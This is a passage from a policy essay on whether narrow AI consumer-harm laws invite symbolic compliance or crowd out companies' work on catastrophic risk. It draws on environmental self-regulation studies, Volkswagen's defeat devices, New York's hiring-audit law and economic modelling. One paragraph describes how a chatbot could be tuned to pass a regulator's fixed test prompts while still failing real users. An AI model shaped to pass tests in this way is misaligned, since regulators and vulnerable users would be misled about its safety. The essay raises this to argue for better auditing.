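If a company obeyed SB 243 perfectly, there would be no policy-practice decoupling, but the law would still be means-ends decoupled when measured against catastrophic risk. SB 243 is meant to protect chatbot users, so this isn't a defect in the law. A policy can only be decoupled from an end that somebody takes it to serve, and the mistake arises only at premise 2, when someone takes a company's crisis protocol as proof of general safety. Stricter enforcement of SB 243 would not correct this mistake, and could encourage it by giving the company a more impressive record to cite.

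### Responsible Care: a code without outside inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the US chemical industry, created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The association required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

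The codes told companies which activities to carry out but not how much pollution to cut. For instance, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

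King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and narrow branch of the industry, and tracked yearly changes in its actual emissions relative to that estimate.

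Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 standard deviations a year, measured on the gap between actual and expected emissions. King and Lenox also ran a model that compares each company only with itself over time, so it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Its estimate had the same sign but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

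A before-and-after comparison supports the same conclusion. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing public attention to companies that had not joined. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so someone looking only at members would have seen large reductions and might have credited Responsible Care. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

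Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox describe how membership could act as a smoke screen. It makes clean and dirty companies look alike, and after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. They also note that the association was protecting the industry's shared reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion of chemical companies without changing how much they polluted.

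The study has limits. Its main company-level model explained less than 7 percent of the variation in yearly improvement. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to show much about how well a company performs. Leaving out accidents is a serious gap in a study of a programme that followed Bhopal, and anyone evaluating rules against AI catastrophes will face the same problem of rare events.

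### The Climate Challenge: early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electric utilities to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) reports that the industry created it to head off regulation while the Clinton administration was considering tradable emission limits. The department wrote on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility chose its own target, reported its own progress, and could leave at any time without penalty.

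Some outsiders treated membership as a sign of good conduct. The Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had committed to cuts equal to 45 percent of what the United States had pledged in 1992. The department imposed no penalty on utilities that broke their commitments.

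Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61 percent of the electricity generated by US utilities. Sixty-two had joined the programme at its official signing ceremony in March 1995, after helping to negotiate it. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never did. Because utilities chose whether and when to join, they first estimated each utility's probability of joining early, late or not at all, then used these probabilities to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000.

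Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no significant difference between participants as a whole and non-participants. Early joiners did significantly better than non-participants, but late joiners did not. The size of the effect for early joiners is uncertain, because the paper gives a relative decrease of 14.1 percent but also calculates that an average utility that joined early would go from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70 percent. The direction of the result is more reliable than either number, but it also needs some caution. The regressions compare levels of emissions and adjust for the share of power from fossil fuels but not for the mix of coal and gas, so early joiners may have been cleaner before the programme began.

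Early joiners were under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on regulatory proceedings, and to be among the biggest sellers in their states. They had also invested more in air pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in them than even the utilities that never joined. By the time they joined, the programme had a public record of success, and a utility could share in that success without contributing much.

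### ISO 14001 and self-policing under the Clean Air Act

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To earn a certificate, a facility must adopt an environmental policy, set targets, train its staff and correct the problems it finds. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions, but an outside auditor must check the management system. Potoski and Prakash called this a "weak sword" because the auditors don't have to publish what they find.

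In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after they adjusted for past emissions, past violations and the decision to seek certification. Their companion article, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations. Wijen, however, calls the evidence on sustainability standards inconclusive and cites several studies that found modest effects, no effect or a negative one.

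Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that committed to self-policing then complied better with the law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises, which limits the usefulness of self-policing for the facilities that most need to improve.

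### Surveillance, outside verification, sanctions and timing

ISO 14001 and Responsible Care both asked for management practices without limiting emissions, but only ISO 14001 required an outside check from the start. ISO 14001's better results fit the view that verification matters but don't prove it, since the two programmes attracted different companies and the researchers used different methods. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, showed that outside auditors can also fail when they depend on the companies they audit.

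The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verified. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research he did with Lenox as playing a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, evidence that a symbolic programme wasn't working helped make it more substantive.

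The evidence on sanctions is harder to interpret. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which an earlier researcher had judged highly successful. The institute could call on a government regulator with the power to close plants. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown in response. This suggests that self-regulation needs a credible threat of punishment. Yet Short and Toffel found that companies were less likely to keep promises they had made under an explicit threat.

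These findings may be compatible. A company that promises to police itself because a regulator has just threatened it mainly wants the threat to go away and can relax once it does, while a company that expects years of inspections has a reason to keep its promise. On this reading, continuing surveillance backed by the power to punish is more effective than a single threat. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

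Joining early is a less reliable sign of sincerity than the Climate Challenge alone would suggest. In Responsible Care, King and Lenox found little evidence that later entrants differed from existing members, and the programme had failed to speed up improvement among members overall. The utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early were also more visible and more closely regulated, so outside scrutiny may have mattered more than when they joined.

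By these criteria, SB 243 partly resembles Responsible Care. The operator writes most of its own protocol and reports on itself, and no outside auditor has to check the protocol or the reports. Unlike Responsible Care, SB 243 is mandatory, and injured users can sue. SB 1119 adds independent audits and enforcement by public prosecutors, which provide much of what Responsible Care lacked.

### Volkswagen and the limits of a precise rule

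Volkswagen's diesel cars suggest that symbolic compliance can occur under specific rules as well as vague ones. Meyer and Rowan gave cars as an example of a product that is hard to protect with appearances alone, because customers and governments can inspect each one. The US limited these diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to 0.07 grams per mile. The law also banned defeat devices, meaning equipment or software that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

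From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

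The fraud came to light through road tests rather than the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organization, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the three, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the limit. Regulators in California and at the EPA pressed the company for an explanation and later refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen then admitted the deception in September 2015. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

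This was an extreme form of policy-practice decoupling, and it was deliberate, whereas Meyer and Rowan described people acting in good faith. The limit applied to the car, but regulators mostly checked it in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that every manufacturer knew in advance. When a rule is precise and its test is predictable, a company knows exactly what it has to satisfy. Wijen also lists predictable inspections among the common flaws of auditing.

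But the rule's precision made a large difference once somebody measured emissions independently. The engineers could compare their readings with a legal limit, and Volkswagen couldn't answer by pointing to its environmental policy or compliance department. An employee challenging a grievance procedure in court had no such number to cite. The case therefore supports a weaker claim, that specific rules make symbolic compliance easier to prove and punish. Even that depends on someone testing outside the expected conditions, and Volkswagen wasn't caught until about six years after the cars went on sale. We also can't tell from a case that was discovered how many similar deceptions succeed.

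Europe's laboratory test was a further problem because it resembled real driving so poorly. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that modern diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit. Some manufacturers reduced emission controls at certain outdoor temperatures and relied on a legal exemption for protecting the engine. This exemption left room for argument even though the numerical limit was precise. Running the same laboratory test more often would not have closed the gap between laboratory and road emissions, and from 2017 the European Union also required new car models to pass a test on the road.

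A chatbot law could have the same problem. Suppose a regulator checks crisis protocols by typing a fixed list of sentences about suicide and counting the referrals. An operator could make its chatbot respond correctly to every sentence on the list and still miss a teenager who describes despair indirectly over several weeks. This could happen without cheating, because engineers trying to raise a test score will concentrate on the test. Auditors would have to vary the conversations, make some of them long, and keep them secret from the operator to find the failure.

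## How AI companies respond to narrow harm rules

New York City began enforcing a narrow AI harm rule, Local Law 144, on July 5, 2023. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

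The audit required by Local Law 144 consists mostly of calculating impact ratios, which compare the rates at which software selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. An independent auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that number, although it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

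### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't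 tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt, or doesn't use such software at all.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than staying silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. Employers therefore have a reason to withhold a poor result, or not to commission an audit at all. This may be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, though fair software would produce the same pattern.

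Most of these employers made no show of complying with Local Law 144, so they are not examples of the symbolic compliance that premise 1 predicts. An employer that uses covered software and publishes nothing is disobeying the law, and one that gives the software's score slightly less weight to fall outside the law's definition is avoiding it. Stricter audit standards would not affect either employer.

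### What the published audits measured

Premise 1 better fits the employers that did publish audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Such software often screens candidates automatically, but the law doesn't cover all automatic screening.

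Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can hide a large disparity. In the example above, suppose another 50 women had applied without recording their sex, and the software had advanced 10 of them. The true selection rate for women would be 52 out of 150, and the impact ratio would be about 0.69 instead of the published 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no apparent violation of the four-fifths rule, but that the tools could often be in violation once the missing applicants were counted.

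The prescribed measure can also miss differences in who gets interviews. For software that scores people, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could show equal rates above the median while interviewing far more men than women. This would be means-ends decoupling, since everyone could follow the rule exactly and still not learn of the disparity.

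Even so, news outlets initially reported that the law made companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and vendors also overstated how complete the audits were. People read too much into a narrow document, as premise 2 predicts, but their conclusions were about hiring bias, the harm it was supposed to measure. Nobody appears to have argued that auditing a résumé filter showed that its vendor was safe in general.

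### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller's office judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

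This resembles judges' deference to grievance procedures but may have a different cause. The judges seem to have taken a mental shortcut, whereas the Comptroller found that the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Training and staff can fix those failures more easily than they can change a judge's assumptions about what a fair employer looks like.

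The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it also had a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

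Additional inspectors will still have to work with the same definition. To show that an employer needed an audit, they must establish how much weight its recruiters gave to a score. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists no new rule on hiring software. The agenda doesn't include all of the department's plans, though, since it also omits AI chatbot rules that WilmerHale reports are now proposed.

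New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, and takes its definition of "automated employment decision tool" from Local Law 144. Earlier research, which Gerchick and colleagues summarize, found that industry lobbying had shaped that definition. Wording that companies influenced in one law can thus pass into another, though the reuse probably does little harm here because the study also covers a separate category of algorithmic tools.

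### Who shaped the chatbot bills of 2026

Chatbot laws are so new that there is better evidence of how companies influenced their text than of how they comply. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Gluck and Fryc's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) reports that most of the transparency provisions would require operators to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Several would also require public reports on safety protocols and incidents.

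In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed. All six had much the same structure as Oregon's law, but with changes that favoured AI companies.

Five of them, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots within another service. That could free Meta and Google from the rules for some of their most popular chatbots, while a start-up with a stand-alone companion app would have to comply. As in New York, the first question about such a law is whom it covers, because a company outside its scope doesn't need even a symbolic crisis protocol.

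The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. SB 243, by contrast, lets injured users sue. Companies have long argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce such laws and often have to ask for money. If an attorney general rarely sues, judges will rarely rule on what the law requires, and each company's own reading will stand in practice, even if no court has adopted it.

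The bills' extra protections for children depend on what the company knows. Hawaii's bill would require a company to give a minor the disclosures only if it had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age. Arizona's bill would protect only "an account holder who is a minor", so it would not cover a 13-year-old using a free chatbot without an account. Jaisimha calls these provisions a "technical loophole", because a company can have good reason to think a user is a child without having been told.

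The industry objects that stricter age rules threaten privacy. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that companies cannot verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. His group argued that even Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on users' activity. This concern is serious because a company has to check adults too in order to identify children, and some adults would not discuss their depression with a chatbot that had a copy of their driving licence. But the argument applies only to duties that depend on age. A company can refer every user who mentions suicide to a crisis line without knowing how old anyone is, as SB 243's protocol already requires.

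Google's role in drafting the bills is only partly clear. It publicly supported them in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to Hawaii's at a hearing. The bills' exemptions had similar wording, which suggests some coordination, but Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about who wrote them. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said technology lobbyists were following a familiar practice of supplying whole bills and using proxy groups to imitate local support. Bagchi said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers, so Google influenced the bills on his account too.

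Lobbying of this kind happens before there is a law to interpret, so it supports the objection that Edelman's theory starts too late. It also makes these bills weaker evidence about narrow rules in general, because other drafters have taken a different approach. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a privacy organization backed by many consumer groups, treats chatbots as products and holds their makers accountable for harm. Under a law like that, the main dispute would be whether the product hurt someone, and posting a protocol would do less to settle it.

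### What companies changed

Some companies did more than add notices. Meta and Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot, have both barred minors from their AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. SB 243 does not require this. Barring a large group of customers costs money and changes who can be harmed, so it is evidence that companies' responses to child-safety pressure are not always symbolic.

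It is much less clear that a statute caused the change. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits over their chatbots, similar to those families brought against OpenAI over suicides. Kentucky's attorney general was also the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state. Such lawsuits give a company a strong reason to act whether or not a legislature has passed a chatbot law. A ban on minors is also only as effective as the company's ability to identify them, so the dispute over age checks applies here too.

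We don't yet have good public evidence on whether chatbot laws have reduced self-harm. California's yearly counts of crisis referrals, which begin in 2027, will not settle the question. Researchers could learn more by holding long test conversations with the same chatbots before and after a law takes effect, or by comparing young users in states with and without such a law. Until someone does this, premise 1 remains unproved for chatbots. Nobody has shown that most of the protocols that companies write for themselves are empty, although such a protocol easily could be.

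### Inside the companies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. They found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine. Companies had adopted more toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but staff often lacked the training and organizational support to use them well, and the tools often didn't suit the product. The reviewers urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

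Most of this research reports what employees told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The reviewers stopped collecting papers in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 243, so their findings describe companies before chatbot laws regulated them. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them unusual knowledge of industry practice but also a stake in how it is portrayed.

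For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees had often made documentation and release reviews routine. They had less success changing the products, because they had no authority over them, depended on support from senior managers and found speculative harms hard to explain to product teams. The researchers describe this gap between procedures and products as decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

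The employees made more progress when they could argue that a change was needed to comply with regulation or improve product quality. This supports both sides of the dispute over premise 1, because many procedures had little effect on products, but a legal requirement was one of the few things that gave these employees leverage. That leverage was roughly limited to what the law required, since Ahlawat and colleagues found that the same arguments did not persuade product teams to act on a broader range of ethical concerns.

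How companies respond also seems to depend on the kind of duty. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, ran a workshop at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. They drew 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and had the developers work out how to meet them. The developers took up requirements that served users or their own work, but saw those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. If that holds more widely, engineers would put more care into SB 243's crisis referrals than into its annual report. This is awkward for regulators because the environmental evidence suggests that outside verification helps keep a programme from becoming symbolic.

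The study covers a single firm, where Jarvers was both a researcher and the AI governance officer. The firm's products were not in the AI Act's high-risk category, so the developers were preparing for duties that did not yet bind them. People might take a record more seriously if an inspector could ask for it.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, claims that more AI regulation can leave an organization with less control over its AI. This goes further than symbolic compliance, which would leave control unchanged. In one example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans. As rules multiply, the bank spreads responsibility among its technology, compliance, legal and data teams, sets up committees that can't veto anything, and relies on an outside vendor's model that none of them can inspect. Each team can document its part, but nobody can quickly stop the system.

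The paper offers propositions for others to test but no data. A researcher could test them by recording who has the authority to halt an AI system, and how long a halt takes, before and after a new rule. New York's hiring law illustrates one part of the argument. It regulates employers, but vendors usually control the software, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack access to the vendor's model and training data. This problem should be smaller at a frontier developer, which trains its own models.

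### Deference written into statute

In the decades after 1964, judges deferred to employers' compliance structures although Congress had not told them to. Some AI laws provide for such deference from the start, through safe harbours or presumptions. A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalty if it has taken listed steps, and a presumption requires the other side to prove that the company fell short.

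The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it, normally after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The act presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. It also protects a company that discovers its own violation through certain means, such as adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A company that finds a violation through an internal review is also protected if it substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one for generative AI from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

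Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, tied its presumption more closely to procedure. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. A company would be presumed to have taken that care if it had carried out the act's other duties, which for users of such systems included a risk-management programme and impact assessments. A company would have a separate defence if it found and cured a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it had taken effect, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how legislators design such clauses than of how courts apply them.

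There is a good argument for these clauses, which make it safer for a company to search for flaws in its own product. Searching creates evidence that others can use against the company, and the same disincentive may keep New York employers from publishing bad audits. The danger is in rewarding a framework or certificate that shows little about the product. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied already held an ISO 42001 certificate, and they point out that this does not automatically make developers aware of what the law requires of each product. A legislature could reduce the danger by protecting only companies that show they found and fixed a particular fault.

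The clause in each law applies only to actions under that law, so neither makes compliance with a consumer rule a defence against a claim about catastrophe. The inference in the Texas law is the opposite of premise 2, because a general risk management programme helps to protect the company against a claim about one specific harm.

### Precise duties and vague ones

Legal endogeneity requires an ambiguous law, and many narrow AI rules are precise. An operator cannot redefine a reminder due every three hours, and an auditor cannot choose a new formula for the impact ratio. But a single law often mixes precise and vague duties. A Washington state proposal of January 2026, as Axios described it, would require a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a hotline, which is easy to check. It would also ban "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with the chatbot.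 Companies might have to decide, for example, whether it is manipulative for a chatbot to say that it missed the user. If their internal policies on such questions come to resemble one another, a judge may later treat those policies as the normal standard of care.

Edelman's theory is most likely to apply to vague duties. When a duty is precise, a company is more likely to perform well only on the test, as Volkswagen did, or to arrange its business so that the rule doesn't apply, as happened in New York under Local Law 144. That law combined an exact formula with a vague scope, and most of the trouble came from the scope.

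It is also too early to tell whether courts will defer. Judges' deference to employers grew over decades, and SB 243 took effect only in January 2026. An early test could come when someone sues a chatbot operator for negligence and the operator points to its SB 243 protocol. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. A judge could therefore examine whether the protocol worked, or cite it approvingly without checking.

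### Has anyone taken consumer compliance as proof of catastrophic safety?

Premise 2 holds only if someone with power over AI companies treats a crisis protocol or a bias audit as evidence of safety in general. There is no known case of a court, agency or legislator treating compliance with a consumer-harm rule as proof that a company's models pose no catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 3444 comes closer than most because it would link protection from liability for catastrophic harm to published safety documents, but those documents concern catastrophic risk itself.

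The closest complaint about legislators comes from Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for an alternative to Hawaii's bill. He told Transformer that weak chatbot laws would let "legislators feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. This is a prediction and, like the evidence from employment law, concerns only the harm that the rule targets.

The lack of cases in courts is weak evidence against crowding out, because courts have had almost no occasion to rule on catastrophic AI risk. Legislators have had many more occasions to address it, so the lack of cases among them is somewhat stronger evidence. But a legislator who felt that AI had been dealt with might skip a hearing on frontier models without recording why.

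The oldest of these laws, New York City's Local Law 144, has not visibly reassured city officials about AI in general. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) discusses it as an example of states and cities acting without comprehensive national legislation, and calls for more safeguards. In October 2026 the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Levine, whose department enforces the hiring law, spoke there. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

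## Crowding out inside the company: measured harms and unmeasured dangers

A narrow harm rule can weaken a company's work on catastrophic risk even if nobody mistakes a crisis protocol for proof of general safety. The company has limited safety staff, and the rule gives it a new reason to assign them to the harm the rule covers. Economists have a standard model of this problem, which they developed to explain how employers pay workers.

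### A model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentive pay, because most jobs include several tasks and employers can measure some of them much better than others. A school can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. If it pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time drilling pupils for tests and less on everything else, so the school may do better with a weak bonus or none.

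The same reasoning applies to a company when a law supplies the bonus. In a simple version, e1 is the company's effort against consumer harm and e2 is its effort against catastrophic risk. Each unit of either brings the company a benefit of 1, for example by protecting its reputation. A narrow rule adds pressure b, which rewards only the work on consumer harm. The company chooses e1 and e2 to maximize

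(1 + b)e1 + e2 − ½e1² − ½e2² − c·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The final term links the two tasks. If c is positive, the tasks compete, so work on one makes the other more expensive, as when both need the same few engineers. If c is negative, they share tools, and work on one makes the other cheaper. (The solution below needs c to lie between −1 and 1.)

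The company stops adding effort to a task when the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, e1 + c·e2 = 1 + b and e2 + c·e1 = 1. Solving them for effort on catastrophic risk gives

e2 = (1 − c(1 + b)) / (1 − c²)

Raising b from 0 to 0.5 then has these effects:

| | Effort on consumer harm (e1) | Effort on catastrophic risk (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (c = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
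| Tasks are independent (c = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Tasks share tools (c = −0.5) | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because c also changes how much safety work costs overall. When the tasks compete, the narrow rule halves the company's effort on catastrophic risk, and a rule twice as strong (b = 1) would eliminate it. When the tasks share tools, the original rule increases that effort by about a sixth. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect depends only on the sign of c, which the two sides disagree about.

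The model predicts more effort on consumer harm for every value of c in the table, so evidence that a company responded to SB 243 by hiring people to work on self-harm can't settle the dispute.

Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. A narrow rule draws staff away from other work only if it takes substantial effort to obey. A lawyer might write a purely symbolic crisis protocol in a few days, which would take almost nobody away from research on dangerous capabilities. But a rule can still draw staff away if it takes a lot of work and achieves little, as can happen under means-ends decoupling.

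Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward for the measurable task, which here would mean a weaker child-safety law. Another option is to keep that law and add pressure to work on catastrophic risk. In the example, adding pressure of c × b, or 0.25 when both are 0.5, brings e2 back to 0.67. A catastrophic-risk rule could therefore be half as strong as the narrow rule and still cancel its effect on e2. But the rule would have to reward the work itself, and a regulator who can't measure that work may end up rewarding documents about it.

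A company can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. Managers would find it harder to borrow staff from a separate catastrophic-risk team whenever a child-safety deadline approached, although the two teams would still compete for money.

### Texas City, 2005

The closest industrial precedent is an oil refinery that BP ran in Texas City, Texas. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting one of its units pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, probably when a diesel truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180.

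Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns common injuries such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a BP bonus plan in which cost targets counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, a measure of personal safety.

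By that measure, the refinery did well. Its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate in July 2004, and before the explosion the rate was a third of the industry average. Over the same period, process safety got worse. Leaks and other failures of equipment to contain its contents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

One episode comes close to testing how rewards affected safety work. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed, and until 2003 this figure counted towards bonuses. It fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process-safety manager said the decline began when BP removed the figure from the bonus formula. This suggests that people did less safety work once BP stopped rewarding it. But we can't infer the sign of c from this, because in the model, removing the reward for e2 lowers e2 even when the two tasks are independent.

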